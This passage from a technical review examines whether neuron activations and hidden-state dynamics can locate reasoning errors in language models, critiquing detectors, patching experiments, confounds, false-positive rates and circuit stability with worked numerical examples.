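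In one example, Llama 2 7B mixed up hours and minutes in a school word problem, and the score fell below zero at the words for these units. Hu and colleagues support the method with individual cases like this one rather than a count of how often the flagged token was the real mistake.

Another problem is that the direction reflects whether the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, not whether the reasoning was correct. A model can follow the instruction and still write 17 × 4 = 58, and the score may stay high despite the error.

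### Finding the first wrong step

A proper test of error localisation needs traces in which someone has already marked the first mistake. ProcessBench provides these for problems from four mathematics datasets, along with traces that contain no errors. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the usual score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of faulty traces in which the detector finds the first wrong step and the share of error-free traces that it accepts. A detector that never flags an error gets 0% on the faulty traces and 100% on the error-free ones, so its score is 0.

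Unlike NeuReasoner, the more recent detector GeoReason (Alvarez and Baheri, 2026, *Where Does Reasoning Break?*) has published results on ProcessBench. It averages the model's last-layer vectors over each step and measures how far and how abruptly that average moves between steps. The idea is that the average moves smoothly while the reasoning is sound and shifts suddenly at the first error.

The method has two versions. The reference version requires labels showing which steps are correct, even for a new trace, so nobody could use it in practice. The usable version is a recurrent network trained to imitate the reference version from the vectors alone. The table compares both versions with two simpler methods on ProcessBench. Token entropy measures the model's uncertainty about its next token, and the linear probe uses each step's average vector.

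| Detector | AUROC for wrong steps | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GeoReason, reference version | 0.91 | 68.7% |
| GeoReason, usable version | 0.75 | 34.4% |
| Linear probe | 0.68 | 24.4% |
| Token entropy | 0.57 | 46.3% |

Token entropy has the lowest AUROC but does better than the usable version of GeoReason at finding the first error. This is possible because every step after the first error is also labelled wrong when computing the AUROC, so a detector can get a high AUROC just by giving later steps higher scores.

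For example, suppose a detector scores each step only by its position, from 1 to 5, in two five-step traces. The first error is at step 2 in one trace and step 4 in the other. If every step from the first error onward counts as wrong, the detector's AUROC over both traces is 0.92. But it first flags the same step in both traces, so it can locate the first error in at most one of them. A high AUROC for individual steps is therefore weak evidence that a detector can locate errors.

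The reference version suggests that the vectors contain a stronger signal, but it uses the labels, which makes the result hard to interpret. It measures each step's distance from the average of the trace's correct steps. Suppose a trace has two correct steps and one wrong step, and all three vectors are random. The average is the midpoint between the two correct vectors, so the wrong step's expected squared distance from it is three times that of either correct step. Some separation would therefore appear even if the vectors contained no information about errors.

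This could also help explain why the reference version works about equally well across models. Its AUROC stayed between 0.90 and 0.92 when Alvarez and Baheri trained it on one of three models (a Qwen, a Llama and a Mistral) and tested it on any of them. The usable version's AUROC was about 0.94 on the model it was trained on, but 0.33 to 0.59 on the other two, where its accuracy at finding the first error also fell from about 75% to between 27% and 35%.

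It also transferred poorly between datasets. On PRM800K, a collection of mathematical solutions with labelled steps, it found the first error 92.9% of the time when its training data included PRM800K, and 9.7% of the time when it was trained only on the other datasets. It may have learned signs of error specific to a particular model or dataset rather than a general one.

### A sudden change need not be a mistake

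Sudden changes, which NeuReasoner and GeoReason associate with errors, also occur in sound reasoning. *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (2026) examined the text around large jumps in a model's internal vectors. Most occurred at ordinary turning points, such as the start of a calculation. The paper calls these spikes "neutral" and uses the surrounding trajectory to interpret each spike. A detector trained on a few faulty steps could easily learn to recognise calculations, where errors are common, instead of errors.

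Even a spike caused by an error can appear several steps after it. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) distinguishes the step where a mistake is made from the step where it first becomes visible. Suppose a model wrongly assumes at step 2 that two lines are parallel, then obtains a negative length at step 7. A neuron that responds to contradictions would spike at step 7, but the correction has to start at step 2. NeuReasoner's window would still include step 2 if it covered eight steps, but not if it covered four.

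Other studies find that correct and incorrect traces differ over time, but don't link the differences to a particular step. *Tracing the Traces* (2025) found that internal vectors moved further in total during incorrect traces and took a more direct path during correct ones. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) compared correct and incorrect traces at the same relative position. In a reasoning model, the amount of change from token to token differed mainly near the end of the trace, and in a non-reasoning model it hardly differed at all. A difference near the end can't locate a mistake made much earlier, and neither can the late shift towards confidence in Qwen3-8B.

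A signal can also appear before any visible mistake. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe on the first step alone predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.787. A detector can therefore predict failure from the beginning or end of a trace without responding to the faulty step.

*Geometry of Reason* (Noël, 2026) also uses spectral entropy and a high-frequency ratio, and classifies mathematical proofs as valid or invalid with 85% to 96% accuracy. But its frequencies describe how attention connects the tokens of a text, not how activity changes over time, and it classifies each proof as a whole rather than its individual steps.

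Work on "reasoning drift" looks for risky patterns across a trace instead of single errors. In *Characterizing and Mitigating Reasoning Drift in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the term for a model getting locked into a flawed way of reasoning. They analysed thousands of traces and found that some forms of drift were common to different models while others were specific to one. Steering the models away from these patterns raised accuracy, including on kinds of tasks not used to build the steering vectors.

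According to an unofficial summary of the drift paper, the method assigns each step one of eight roles, such as setting up the problem, planning, calculating or checking. For each kind of transition between roles, it stores the average activations from successful and unsuccessful continuations. At each new token, it compares the current activations with both averages and steers the model if the activations are closer to the unsuccessful average. One risky transition in the summary is going straight from the question to a plan without setting up the problem. A model can do this without writing anything false, so a high drift score may be a reason to intervene even when no step is wrong.

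## Can comparing versions of a question show which neurons produce a mistake?

A second version of the question can supply the reference that a single trace lacks, by showing how the neurons behave when the model gets the answer right. Models often solve one version and fail on another that means the same thing, such as a sum written in symbols and the same sum in words. Since the right answer is the same, the cause of the failure must lie somewhere in the differences between the two runs. Researchers look for it as follows:

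1. Find two versions of a question, one that the model gets right and one that it gets wrong.
2. Run both and record each neuron's activation at matching tokens. The versions often differ in length, so this is usually the last token before the answer.
3. Rank the neurons by how much their activations change, or by difference times gradient.
4. In the failed run, replace the activations of the top neurons with their values from the successful run, or ablate them, and see whether the answer changes.
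5. Repeat the intervention with randomly chosen neurons.

Step 4 is necessary because many neurons respond to the wording itself. Suppose the wrong answer's logit is 2 higher than the right answer's in the failed run. The table shows how replacing each of three made-up neurons would change this lead.

| Neuron | Successful run | Failed run | Change | Lead after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
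| F | 0.2 | 6.2 | +6.0 | 2.0 |
| G | 3.0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| H | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

Neuron F's activation changes most between the two versions but has no effect on the answer. Restoring neuron G's activation removes three quarters of the wrong answer's lead. Neuron H is equally active in both runs, so replacing its activation does nothing, even if the model couldn't answer either version without it.

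Ablation can have the opposite effect from replacement. If G's effect is proportional to its activation, setting that activation to zero would increase the wrong answer's lead from 2 to 3.5, because G was already too weak. Ablation repairs an error only when the neurons were pushing the model towards the wrong answer.

### Is 9.11 bigger than 9.8?

In October 2024, the research organisation Transluce released Monitor, a tool for viewing and changing the activity of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. One demonstration examined the model's error of saying that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* recounts that Monitor, which groups active neurons by topic, linked the error to neurons for the September 11 attacks and for Bible verses. Both topics could plausibly explain the error, since September 11 comes after September 8 and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. Removing the verse neurons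 raised accuracy by 21 percentage points.

This is evidence that the verse neurons contributed to some of the errors. But Monitor had found them from their activity on a question the model got wrong, and they might be just as active when it answers correctly. Gustavo Sandoval's *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* uses Monitor to compare a chat format in which the model fails with a plain format in which it succeeds. The paper lists ten neurons that are active at "9.11". The most active rose only from 1.68 in the plain format to 1.80 in the chat format, and eight others rose by 0.06 or 0.07. Their activity at these tokens therefore does little to explain why the model fails in the chat format.

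Sandoval also compared neurons directly, subtracting each neuron's activation at the end of the working prompt from its activation at the end of the failing one, for every neuron in layers 7 to 15. He took the eight neurons with the largest increases and set them all to the same fixed value while the model answered. He tried values from 0 down to −5 in steps of 0.25, with 20 answers at each, looking for one that would remove the error without making the text incoherent. He found none. Steering the eight neurons towards their values in the working format also failed, even when he multiplied the shift by up to ten.

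Sandoval concludes that the neurons behind the error are also the ones the model needs for comparing decimals, so suppressing them can't help. A simpler explanation is that these neurons don't cause the error. Most of the eight had almost the same activation in both formats, and the largest gap he mentions is 0.113, which is strange for a group with the largest increases among about 129,000 neurons. This may be because the scores compare two prompts that both fail. In the main text, Sandoval reports that the model always fails when the question follows "Q:" and the answer follows "A:", but in the appendix on neurons he uses this layout as the prompt that works.

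The ablation value of −5 was also extreme. The ten neurons Sandoval lists had activations between 0.01 and 1.80, so setting neurons like these to −5 would take them far outside their usual range. In a gated neuron, it would also add a large reversed copy of the output vector to the residual stream.

Sandoval copied activity from the plain format into the failing "Q:" and "A:" format, one part of the model at a time. The successful repair came from copying attention activity.

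| Part copied from the working run | Repairs |
|---|---|
| All of layer 10 | 0% |
| MLP block of layer 10 | 0% |
| Attention block of layer 9 or 11 | 0% |
| Attention block of layer 10 | 100% |
| Any 8 even-numbered attention heads in layer 10 | 100% |

Copying in the other direction, from the failing format into the working one, made the model give the wrong answer. This two-way result is stronger evidence than a repair alone, because merely disturbing the failed run could also repair it.

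The percentages come from up to 1,000 trials, but greedy decoding made these repetitions of the same calculation rather than independent tests. Sandoval tried five pairs of numbers. The model failed on only two of them in the "Q:" and "A:" format, and the repair worked for 9.8 and 9.11 but never for 10.9 and 10.11. The finding about even-numbered heads also needs replication, because the numbering of heads within a layer is largely arbitrary. Sandoval also contradicts this finding in the paper's introduction, writing that a repair requires all 32 heads.

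It is also unclear what the repair transferred. The method copies activity position by position, but adding "Q:" shifts every later word, so the activity for one word is copied onto a different one. The experiment suggests that attention in layer 10 can determine the answer for this pair of numbers, but it does not identify the neurons that turn the attention output into "9.11".

Eight neurons may be too few. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reported a similar result for neurons whose activity predicts hallucinations (false or invented answers). Setting these neurons to zero in three models changed the hallucination rate by only 0.2 percentage points on 200 held-out questions per subject. They made up less than 0.1% of each model's neurons, and the paper suggests that many others serve the same function. Arora and colleagues' attribution method selected 257 neurons for the much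 simpler Dallas question.

### Moving arithmetic from one format to another

The format of a calculation can greatly affect a model's accuracy. Naganna and colleagues gave three Llama models 2,520 multiplications in three formats. The table shows the percentage each model got right.

| Model | Symbols | Python code | Word problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.0 | 73.3 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.0 | 90.3 | 49.0 |
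| Llama 3 8B | 75.4 | 96.9 | 65.3 |

A model that solves a multiplication problem when it is written in code, but not when it is written in symbols, must have a way of doing the multiplication. The failure could mean that the symbolic version activates different neurons, or that it activates the same neurons at the wrong strengths.

To find out, Naganna and colleagues first looked for neurons that do arithmetic, using only problems that the model solved. This differs from Sandoval's search, which ranked neurons by how they changed between success and failure. They paired each problem with another one that has different numbers, copied one neuron's activation from the second problem into the first, and scored the effect:

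effect = ½ × [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

Here r is the answer to the first problem and r′ the answer to the second, and P and P\* are probabilities before and after the copying. Suppose the first problem is 7 + 5 and the second is 9 + 4. If copying a neuron lowers the probability of 12 from 0.8 to 0.5 and raises the probability of 13 from 0.01 to 0.02, the two terms are 1 and 0.6, so the effect is 0.8.

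They estimated this score as the difference times the gradient and measured it exactly only for the most promising neurons. They did this for each of the three formats and kept the neurons that ranked highly in all of them. The overlap between formats was greatest for the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. When they replaced the shared neurons' activations with averages, the models quickly lost the ability to do the arithmetic, while doing the same to random neurons had little effect.

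They then patched the shared neurons in problems that a model solved in code or words but failed in symbols, using up to 600 problems for each combination. Patching about 50 neurons per layer was enough to correct 97% of addition and subtraction errors. For multiplication, patching corrected 80% to 85% of errors. For division, it corrected about 90% when the activations came from word problems, but results were less consistent with activations from code. Patching the same number of random neurons corrected almost no errors.

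Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the state of shared neurons, not from separate sets of neurons for each format. The repair fits this conclusion, but it is less surprising given how they chose the neurons. A neuron scores highly if copying its activation from another problem pushes the model towards that problem's answer. When the other problem is the same sum in a different format, that answer is also correct for the original problem. Copying the activations of a group of such neurons should therefore correct the error, whatever caused it.

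The neurons also seem to carry information about the answer. Naganna and colleagues labelled each neuron by the numerical patterns it responds to, such as a range of values or a particular digit. For symbolic addition in the largest model, about four in five labels described the result, and the rest described the numbers being added. On average over the four operations, only 31% of the shared neurons had exactly the same labels in all three formats.

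Copying activations from a different problem would help show what the neurons carry. Suppose the model fails on 15 + 8, and we copy activations from a successful run on 12 + 7. If the neurons carry the answer, the model should output 19. If they carry a general state that allows it to add correctly, it should output 23. Copying from a successful run on 15 + 8 would give 23 in both cases. The study's design includes copying from different problems, but Naganna and colleagues discuss recovery rates only for matching problems and random neurons.

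Even if the neurons do more than carry the answer, the error probably began earlier in the computation. The neurons have the same weights in every format, so only different input can make them behave differently. In Llama 3 8B, the study examined neurons in the second half of the model, from layer 16 on, so the wrong information must have come from earlier in the model or from an attention head in the later layers. The experiment therefore shows where the error can be corrected, but not where it started.

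### Examples that teach a false rule

Researchers can also leave the question unchanged and add something misleading to the prompt, as Li, Liu and colleagues did with their false worked examples. A prompt might show several calculations in which an object twice as heavy falls twice as fast, then ask how long a real object takes to fall. Their test set covers 700 false theories in seven subjects, and each question has a true answer and one that follows from the false theory.

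Removing the examples raised the share of true answers by an average of 30 percentage points among responses from Qwen3 models that matched one of the two answers. Removing the statement of the theory but keeping the examples raised it by only 7.5 points. Newer models are vulnerable too. True answers made up 55% of the matching responses for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

For the neuron experiment, Li, Liu and colleagues measured activations with and without the examples, just before the first token at which the true and false answers differ. They left out five theories that had no such token. They ranked the neurons by multiplying three quantities:

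score = |O| × S × C

O is the change in the neuron's activation multiplied by its direct effect on the choice between the two answers, averaged over theories. S is the average change in activation divided by its standard deviation, and C is the sign consistency. The researchers considered only neurons whose activation rose on average, whose output favoured the false answer and whose change had the same sign for at least 60% of theories.

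Multiplying the three quantities lets a very large O compensate for an unreliable change. The top neuron's change had the same sign for 294 of the 486 theories used to choose neurons (60.5%), barely above the threshold. Its average change was only 0.14 standard deviations. It ranked first because its O was about 23 times that of the second neuron.

Replacing 50 neurons produced the largest shift towards the true answer on the 209 held-out theories, the 0.069 mentioned earlier. This is a difference in logits, so it multiplies the odds of the true answer over the false one by about 1.07. If the true answer had a probability of 40% and the false one 60%, the true answer would rise to 41.7%. By comparison, patching neurons in the Dallas example shifted the balance between two answers by 5.71.

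For comparison with each group, Li, Liu and colleagues drew five random sets of neurons from the same layers whose activations changed by similar amounts relative to their standard deviations. None of these sets shifted the balance by more than 0.02 in either direction. The effect of the top 50 therefore seems specific to those neurons, but the top five shifted the balance by 0.024, which is only just outside this range.

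Replacing the top five neurons together shifted the balance by 0.024, much less than the shift of 1.03 towards the true answer that the top neuron's O of about −1.03 might suggest for that neuron alone. The figures aren't directly comparable, because O leaves out the rescaling that the model applies to the residual stream before computing logits. The average could also depend on a few theories with very large changes. Still, the difference is a good reason to test a high-ranking neuron with an intervention before concluding that it matters.

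Li, Liu and colleagues say their results are consistent with a "partially concentrated" pathway in the late layers, and that these neurons may not be the only ones involved. They don't report that replacing these neurons changed any answers, whereas removing the examples changed many. Most of the examples' influence must therefore pass through other neurons or through attention.

### Rewording problems that take several steps

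None of these repairs involves a reasoning trace. The arithmetic study measures a single answer token, and the study of false rules measures the first token that distinguishes two answers. In the decimal comparison, the model generates a short reply, but the mistake is naming the wrong number.

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, compared full written solutions to school word problems. They made 677 pairs from GSM8K, each with an original problem and a reworded version that should have the same answer. In 341 pairs they changed the characters' names, and in 336 they changed the number format, such as from "$5" to "5 dollars". They counted a flip when a model solved the original but not the reworded version. The table shows the flip rates and how many flips three kinds of intervention repaired.

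| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips, names changed | 27.3% | 23.5% | 18.2% |
| Flips, number format changed | 63.1% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
| Flips, all pairs | 45.1% | 33.5% | 28.8% |
| Repaired by patching | 3 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Repaired by ablating an MLP block | 21 of 60 | 46 of 60 | 29 of 60 |
| Repaired by steering | 16 of 305 | 27 of 222 | 14 of 195 |

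Some flips would occur even if rewording made the problems no harder, because a small change to the prompt can act like a fresh attempt. If a model solves a problem 60% of the time, the chance that it gets the original right and the reworded version wrong is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%. This chance peaks at 25%, for problems the model solves half the time. The flip rates for changed names are therefore about what fresh attempts could produce. The rates for changed number formats are well above 25%, so those changes must have had a further effect. Part of that effect may have been on how the models wrote their answers, such as adding a unit that the grading did not expect.

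Han and colleagues count only answers that change from right to wrong. Counting changes from wrong to right as well would help separate chance from real sensitivity to wording. Word problems also involve several skills at once. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) notes that most rewording tests make it hard to tell whether the model fails at the operation being tested or at something else, such as resolving an ambiguity.

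Han and colleagues used the logit lens to see where the model's processing of the two versions diverges. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to the residual stream after each layer, showing which token the model would predict if it stopped there. In pairs that flipped, the predictions first differed about two layers earlier than in pairs that did not. They also calculated the share of later layers at which the difference between the predictions grew. This share predicted flips with an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.68, depending on the model.

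They then took 60 flips from each model and, one layer at a time, copied the residual stream from the original problem into the reworded one at the tokens where the two problems differed. This corrected 43 of Llama's 60 flips but almost none in the other two models. Han and colleagues therefore call Llama's failures "localized", meaning that a patch at a single layer can correct them. Because the patch replaces the whole residual stream at those tokens, it can link an error to a layer but not to particular neurons.

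Steering casts doubt on whether Llama's errors have a common location that can be fixed. For each model, Han and colleagues averaged the differences between the original and reworded runs, then added this average while the model solved the reworded problems. This repaired only 12% of Llama's flips, compared with 72% for patching. Averaging keeps what the problems share and loses what is specific to each one. Patching may therefore work mainly by supplying information about the particular problem, possibly including its answer, rather than by correcting a shared fault.

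The ablation results are also difficult to interpret. Han and colleagues set the output of each MLP block to zero, one block at a time, and counted a flip as repaired if this worked in any layer. The Qwen model has 28 layers, so each problem had 28 chances to be repaired. On average, about one attempt in 13 succeeded. A comparison with random disturbances of the same size would show how many of these repairs happened by chance. Chance is a plausible explanation for Qwen, because copying activity from the successful run never repaired a flip, while zeroing an entire block often did.

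Deleting a block could also help because the block actually contributes to the mistake. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied why language models make mistakes when closing brackets in code. It found that many attention heads and neurons make separate predictions, and that errors occur when the unreliable ones outweigh the reliable ones. If arithmetic errors arise in the same way, deleting a block could remove enough unreliable predictions for the model to give the right answer. Ranking neurons one at a time might not reveal the cause of such an error, because it would depend on the balance between many components.

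The models wrote full solutions, but the internal analysis focuses on the answer token, which comes too late to find the faulty step. In the pencil problem, the model had already written 58, 398 and 360 before giving its answer. The neurons active at that point could be working correctly and just copying the last result. Han and colleagues acknowledge that rewording may also affect earlier steps.

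Patching during a long solution also needs a comparison with random activations. *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches* (Tai, 2026) tested patches at the start of written solutions and found that activations from a successful run had no large advantage over random ones in two of the four settings.

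## What besides the error could explain a difference in neuron activity?

Even if a neuron doesn't respond to the error, it may be more active in faulty traces than in sound ones because the faulty traces come from harder questions, are longer or use different words. Each of these explanations needs its own test.

### Hard questions

Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly in nine of ten attempts and a hard question correctly in one of ten. A detector gives every attempt at the hard question the same high error score and every attempt at the easy one the same low score. Pairing each of the ten wrong attempts with each of the ten correct ones gives 100 pairs. The detector ranks 81 pairs correctly and one incorrectly, and the other 18 are ties because both attempts are at the same question. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is 0.90, although it has no information about the reasoning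 in any attempt.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses this as a formula:

AUROC (all pairs) = λ × AUROC (same question) + (1 − λ) × AUROC (different questions)

λ is the share of pairings that come from the same question, which is 0.18 in the example. A study with one attempt per question has a λ of 0, so even a very high AUROC may reflect only how difficult the questions are.

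Bulut tested a probe on 128 MATH problems that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had attempted 256 times each. After only four tokens, the probe predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.849. When comparing attempts at the same problem, the probe scored 0.496, no better than guessing, on the 22 problems with enough correct and incorrect attempts. For 192,315 answers from DeepSeek-R1, Bulut predicted whether each was correct from the model's other answers to the same question, usually only one. These predictions reached an AUROC of 0.873 without using the trace.

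Probes do seem to find some information about the individual attempt. A probe that Bulut trained to ignore differences between problems reached 0.556 after 32 tokens. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found a stronger signal in a small model that runs its layers four times per token. A probe that used the first 48 tokens of each attempt gave the correct attempt the better score in 74% of 73 pairs of attempts at the same logic question. The same test was inconclusive on school mathematics.

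*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* also compared attempts at the same question, using five traces for each of 50 problems. Bulut points out that this check covered probes on complete traces but not the first-step probe, which had an AUROC of 0.787. The first-step probe may therefore have detected mainly how difficult the problem was.

AdaRAS avoids this problem by balancing correct and incorrect traces for each question.

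### Long answers and late tokens

Answer length could explain the difference, because wrong answers are often longer and a model's internal activity differs between long and short answers. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on individual reasoning steps. The features associated with answers under 1,000 tokens clustered separately from those associated with answers over 8,000, most clearly in the middle and late layers.

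Length can even determine which answers count as wrong. When Kirin limited answers to school mathematics problems to 224 tokens, 60.6% counted as correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that could be graded were correct. Many of the answers counted as wrong under the shorter limit were unfinished, so neuron activity that predicted these errors would have reflected length.

One way to control for length is to compare traces after the same number of tokens. Chen and colleagues did this and found that correct attempts still had fewer active neurons, so length doesn't explain the whole difference.

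Matching the token count doesn't fully control for position. After 500 tokens, a 600-token trace is almost finished and a 5,000-token trace has barely begun. Comparing the traces at their midpoints matches the fraction completed but not the token count, which is 300 in one and 2,500 in the other. Only traces of similar length can match in both respects. Position matters because the information in a model's activations changes as it writes. In Bulut's experiment, the AUROC over all problems fell from 0.849 at token 4 to about 0.55 from token 32 onward, probably because information about the question faded.

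### Words that accompany mistakes

Faulty reasoning also tends to use different words. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) found that "might", "could" and "I think" were more common in incorrect mathematical explanations. *Know When to Stop* (2026) found that phrases such as "wait, no" were more than four times as common in incorrect traces. A neuron that helps a model write "wait" would therefore be more active in incorrect traces, even if it had no connection to the original mistake.

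Hedging words are only weak evidence that a particular answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of correct ones, but hedging distinguished the two with an AUROC of only 0.56.

Comparing activations at the same word, as Ait Hou and Hwa did, removes the direct effect of the current word but not the effect of earlier ones. Researchers can also train a detector on the text alone and measure how much adding the internal activity improves detection. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) did this with the models' full internal vectors in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. Their baseline combined the prompt, the answer's wording and length, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers.

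For Llama 3.1 8B, adding the internal vectors raised the AUROC by 0.004 when the model had to recall cybersecurity identifiers, and by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions when the baseline included the full response. The first gain was small partly because the baseline was already near the maximum. For the Qwen model in the study, the identifier in the answer was enough to reach an AUROC of 0.98. Kirin similarly found that a language model trained to predict correctness from the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe.

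If a detector that uses only the text predicts errors equally well, there is no practical reason to measure neurons for prediction. The neurons may still be relevant to the error, because the model also produced the text.

### Before and after the mistake

A mistake changes the text that follows it. *Oops, Wait* (2026) found that "wait" often appears in incorrect traces when the model is revising its reasoning. *Know When to Stop* found that incorrect traces contained more recalculated numbers and more self-contradiction than correct traces of similar length. So neurons involved in checking and revising may be more active in incorrect traces because of a mistake that other neurons caused.

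Averaging over a whole trace favours these later effects because they can last much longer than the cause. Suppose a mistake comes at token 300 of a 1,000-token trace, and one neuron contributes to it while another responds to it.

| Neuron | When it is active | Activation | Average over the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes to the mistake | 10 tokens before it | 5 | 0.05 |
| Responds to the mistake | 700 tokens after it | 0.5 | 0.35 |

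If both neurons are inactive in correct traces, the neuron that responds to the mistake scores seven times as high as the other. This applies to AdaRAS, which averages activity over the whole trace to capture what Dong, Yan and colleagues call "sustained activation patterns". Such an average can help predict a wrong answer, but finding the source of the error requires measuring activity from before it occurs.

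It can be hard to tell which text comes before a model reaches a conclusion or makes an error. Kirin first used only the text before the model's final-answer line, but in 56% of the gradable answers to 510 logic questions, that text already contained the correct conclusion. A study of errors has the same problem if it treats the first visible contradiction as the time of the mistake, because the mistake may have happened earlier.

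When researchers insert a mistake into a solution, they know where it is. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered correct solutions that Gemma 2 9B had written and trained probes on the model's internal vectors before, at and after the change. The probes predicted whether the model would carry the error forward. This design is suited to studying how a model responds to a mistake, but it can't show how a model's own mistakes arise, because the researchers made the mistake themselves.

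Comparing two continuations of the same text does not show which neurons made an error likely. Suppose a model has written "17 × 4 =" and continues with 58 in one run and 68 in another. Every activation up to the equals sign is the same in both runs, so the answers differ only because the next token was chosen at random. The neurons determined how likely 58 was, but finding the ones that raised its probability requires an intervention or a comparison with a context in which 58 was less likely.

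### False hits and false alarms

Even with every confound removed, a search through enough neurons will find some that differ by chance. Suppose we test 400,000 neurons, slightly fewer than Llama 3.1 8B has, and keep those whose difference would occur by chance only 0.1% of the time. If no neuron has any relation to errors, we should still expect

400,000 × 0.001 = 400 false hits

If the search finds 600 neurons, about 400 of them could be false hits. Retesting those 400 on new questions with the same threshold would leave 0.4 on average. Neurons tend to vary together, so the number of false hits in one search could be far from 400. A good way to estimate this number is to shuffle the "correct" and "incorrect" labels within each question and repeat the whole search many times. Methods that always take the top 50 neurons need this check too, because they return 50 neurons even when none matters.

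A detector built from real signals can still produce mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose 10% of steps are wrong, and a detector flags 80% of the wrong steps and clears 80% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 steps, it flags 80 of the 100 wrong ones and 180 of the 900 correct ones. The share of its alarms that are right is

80 / (80 + 180) ≈ 31%

On a test set with equal numbers of correct and wrong steps, 80% of the same detector's alarms would be right. When 10% of steps are wrong, it would have to flag fewer than 9% of the correct steps for half its alarms to be right. By the same calculation, about 42% to 47% of the alarms from NeuReasoner's detector for errors within a step would be right.

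False alarms also accumulate over a trace. A detector that flags 20% of correct steps would raise an average of four false alarms in a correct 20-step solution. If the alarms were independent, it would flag no steps in such a solution only about 1% of the time.

### Features that seemed to represent reasoning

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether comparing two kinds of text identifies the features researchers think it does. They used features that sparse autoencoders had learned from six open models. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features whose activations differed most between reasoning traces and ordinary web text.

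They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, between 45% and 90% of the features became noticeably more active. These features could therefore be responding to words that are common in reasoning, such as "wait", rather than to the reasoning itself.

Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples to 248 of the features that had passed this test. Gemini wrote texts without reasoning that strongly activated the feature, and reworded reasoning traces so that the feature became nearly inactive. Gemini produced counterexamples for every feature, and none of the features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

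This standard is strict, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples for each feature, and it is unclear how many useful features would pass. Ma and colleagues also accept that a feature could combine a verbal cue with some aspect of reasoning, or that reasoning could be spread across many features.

The result is relevant to neurons because studies such as AdaRAS also select neurons by comparing two groups of texts, and the groups may differ in vocabulary.

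The analogy is weaker in other respects. Ma and colleagues' mathematical explanation of why autoencoders might favour verbal cues depends on the penalty that keeps most features inactive. In their simplified model, the penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the size of each feature and sets the small ones to zero. Suppose a cue such as "wait" has strength 1 in a single direction, while the rest of the reasoning signal has the same total strength spread over 100 directions, with 0.1 in each. Subtracting 0.2 leaves 0.8 of the cue and nothing of the rest. Ordinary language models have no such penalty on their neurons, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

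Correct and incorrect traces for the same question also share much more vocabulary than reasoning traces and web pages do. A neuron that responds to "wait" may still be useful for predicting errors, even if it can't help locate their source. Researchers could run the same test on neurons by inserting words like "wait" into correct traces and rewording incorrect ones.

### Would a second search find the same components?

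A circuit is a set of connections between a model's components that is supposed to account for one of the model's behaviours. Researchers often find circuits with versions of the difference-times-gradient score, so the stability of circuits gives some idea of how stable lists of neurons might be. They usually measure this stability with the Jaccard index. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.33 share half their connections.

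Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the search on 100 resampled versions of each dataset. The average index was 0.56, and results varied more in Llama 3.2 1B than in GPT-2 Small, a smaller model. Changing the settings of the analysis could reduce the overlap with a typical circuit to less than 0.1. But some of these circuits had ten or fewer connections, so a difference of only a few connections greatly reduced the overlap.

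In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (June 2026), Wu, Tonin and Cevher traced part of the variation to sentence structure. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the sentence patterns fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. On two coding tasks in other small models, the average index between patterns ranged from 0.21 to 0.45. A better score reduced the variation from resampling, but not from sentence structure. Wu and colleagues conclude that finding one circuit for a whole task may be impossible.

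In one test, researchers took the circuit found for one sentence and used it on another. The model's preference for the intended verb form changed from +0.12 to −0.22, so it now favoured the wrong form. The researchers interpret this as the circuit acting against its purpose. But the method fixes all other connections at their values from a prompt that favours the wrong form, so a circuit that did nothing might have produced a similar result.

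These circuits consist of connections, so two different circuits could still involve many of the same neurons. The tasks are also much simpler than multi-step reasoning. Even so, the results are a good reason to repeat a search such as AdaRAS's on resampled problems. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring an average index of at least 0.8 before calling a circuit stable.

### Labels from other models, and models of other sizes

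Marking the wrong steps by hand is slow, so researchers often have another model do it. Suppose that model correctly labels 90% of wrong steps and 95% of correct ones. If 100 of 1,000 steps are wrong, it labels 90 of them as wrong, along with 45 correct ones. A third of the steps it labels wrong are therefore correct, and a perfect detector would be scored as missing them.

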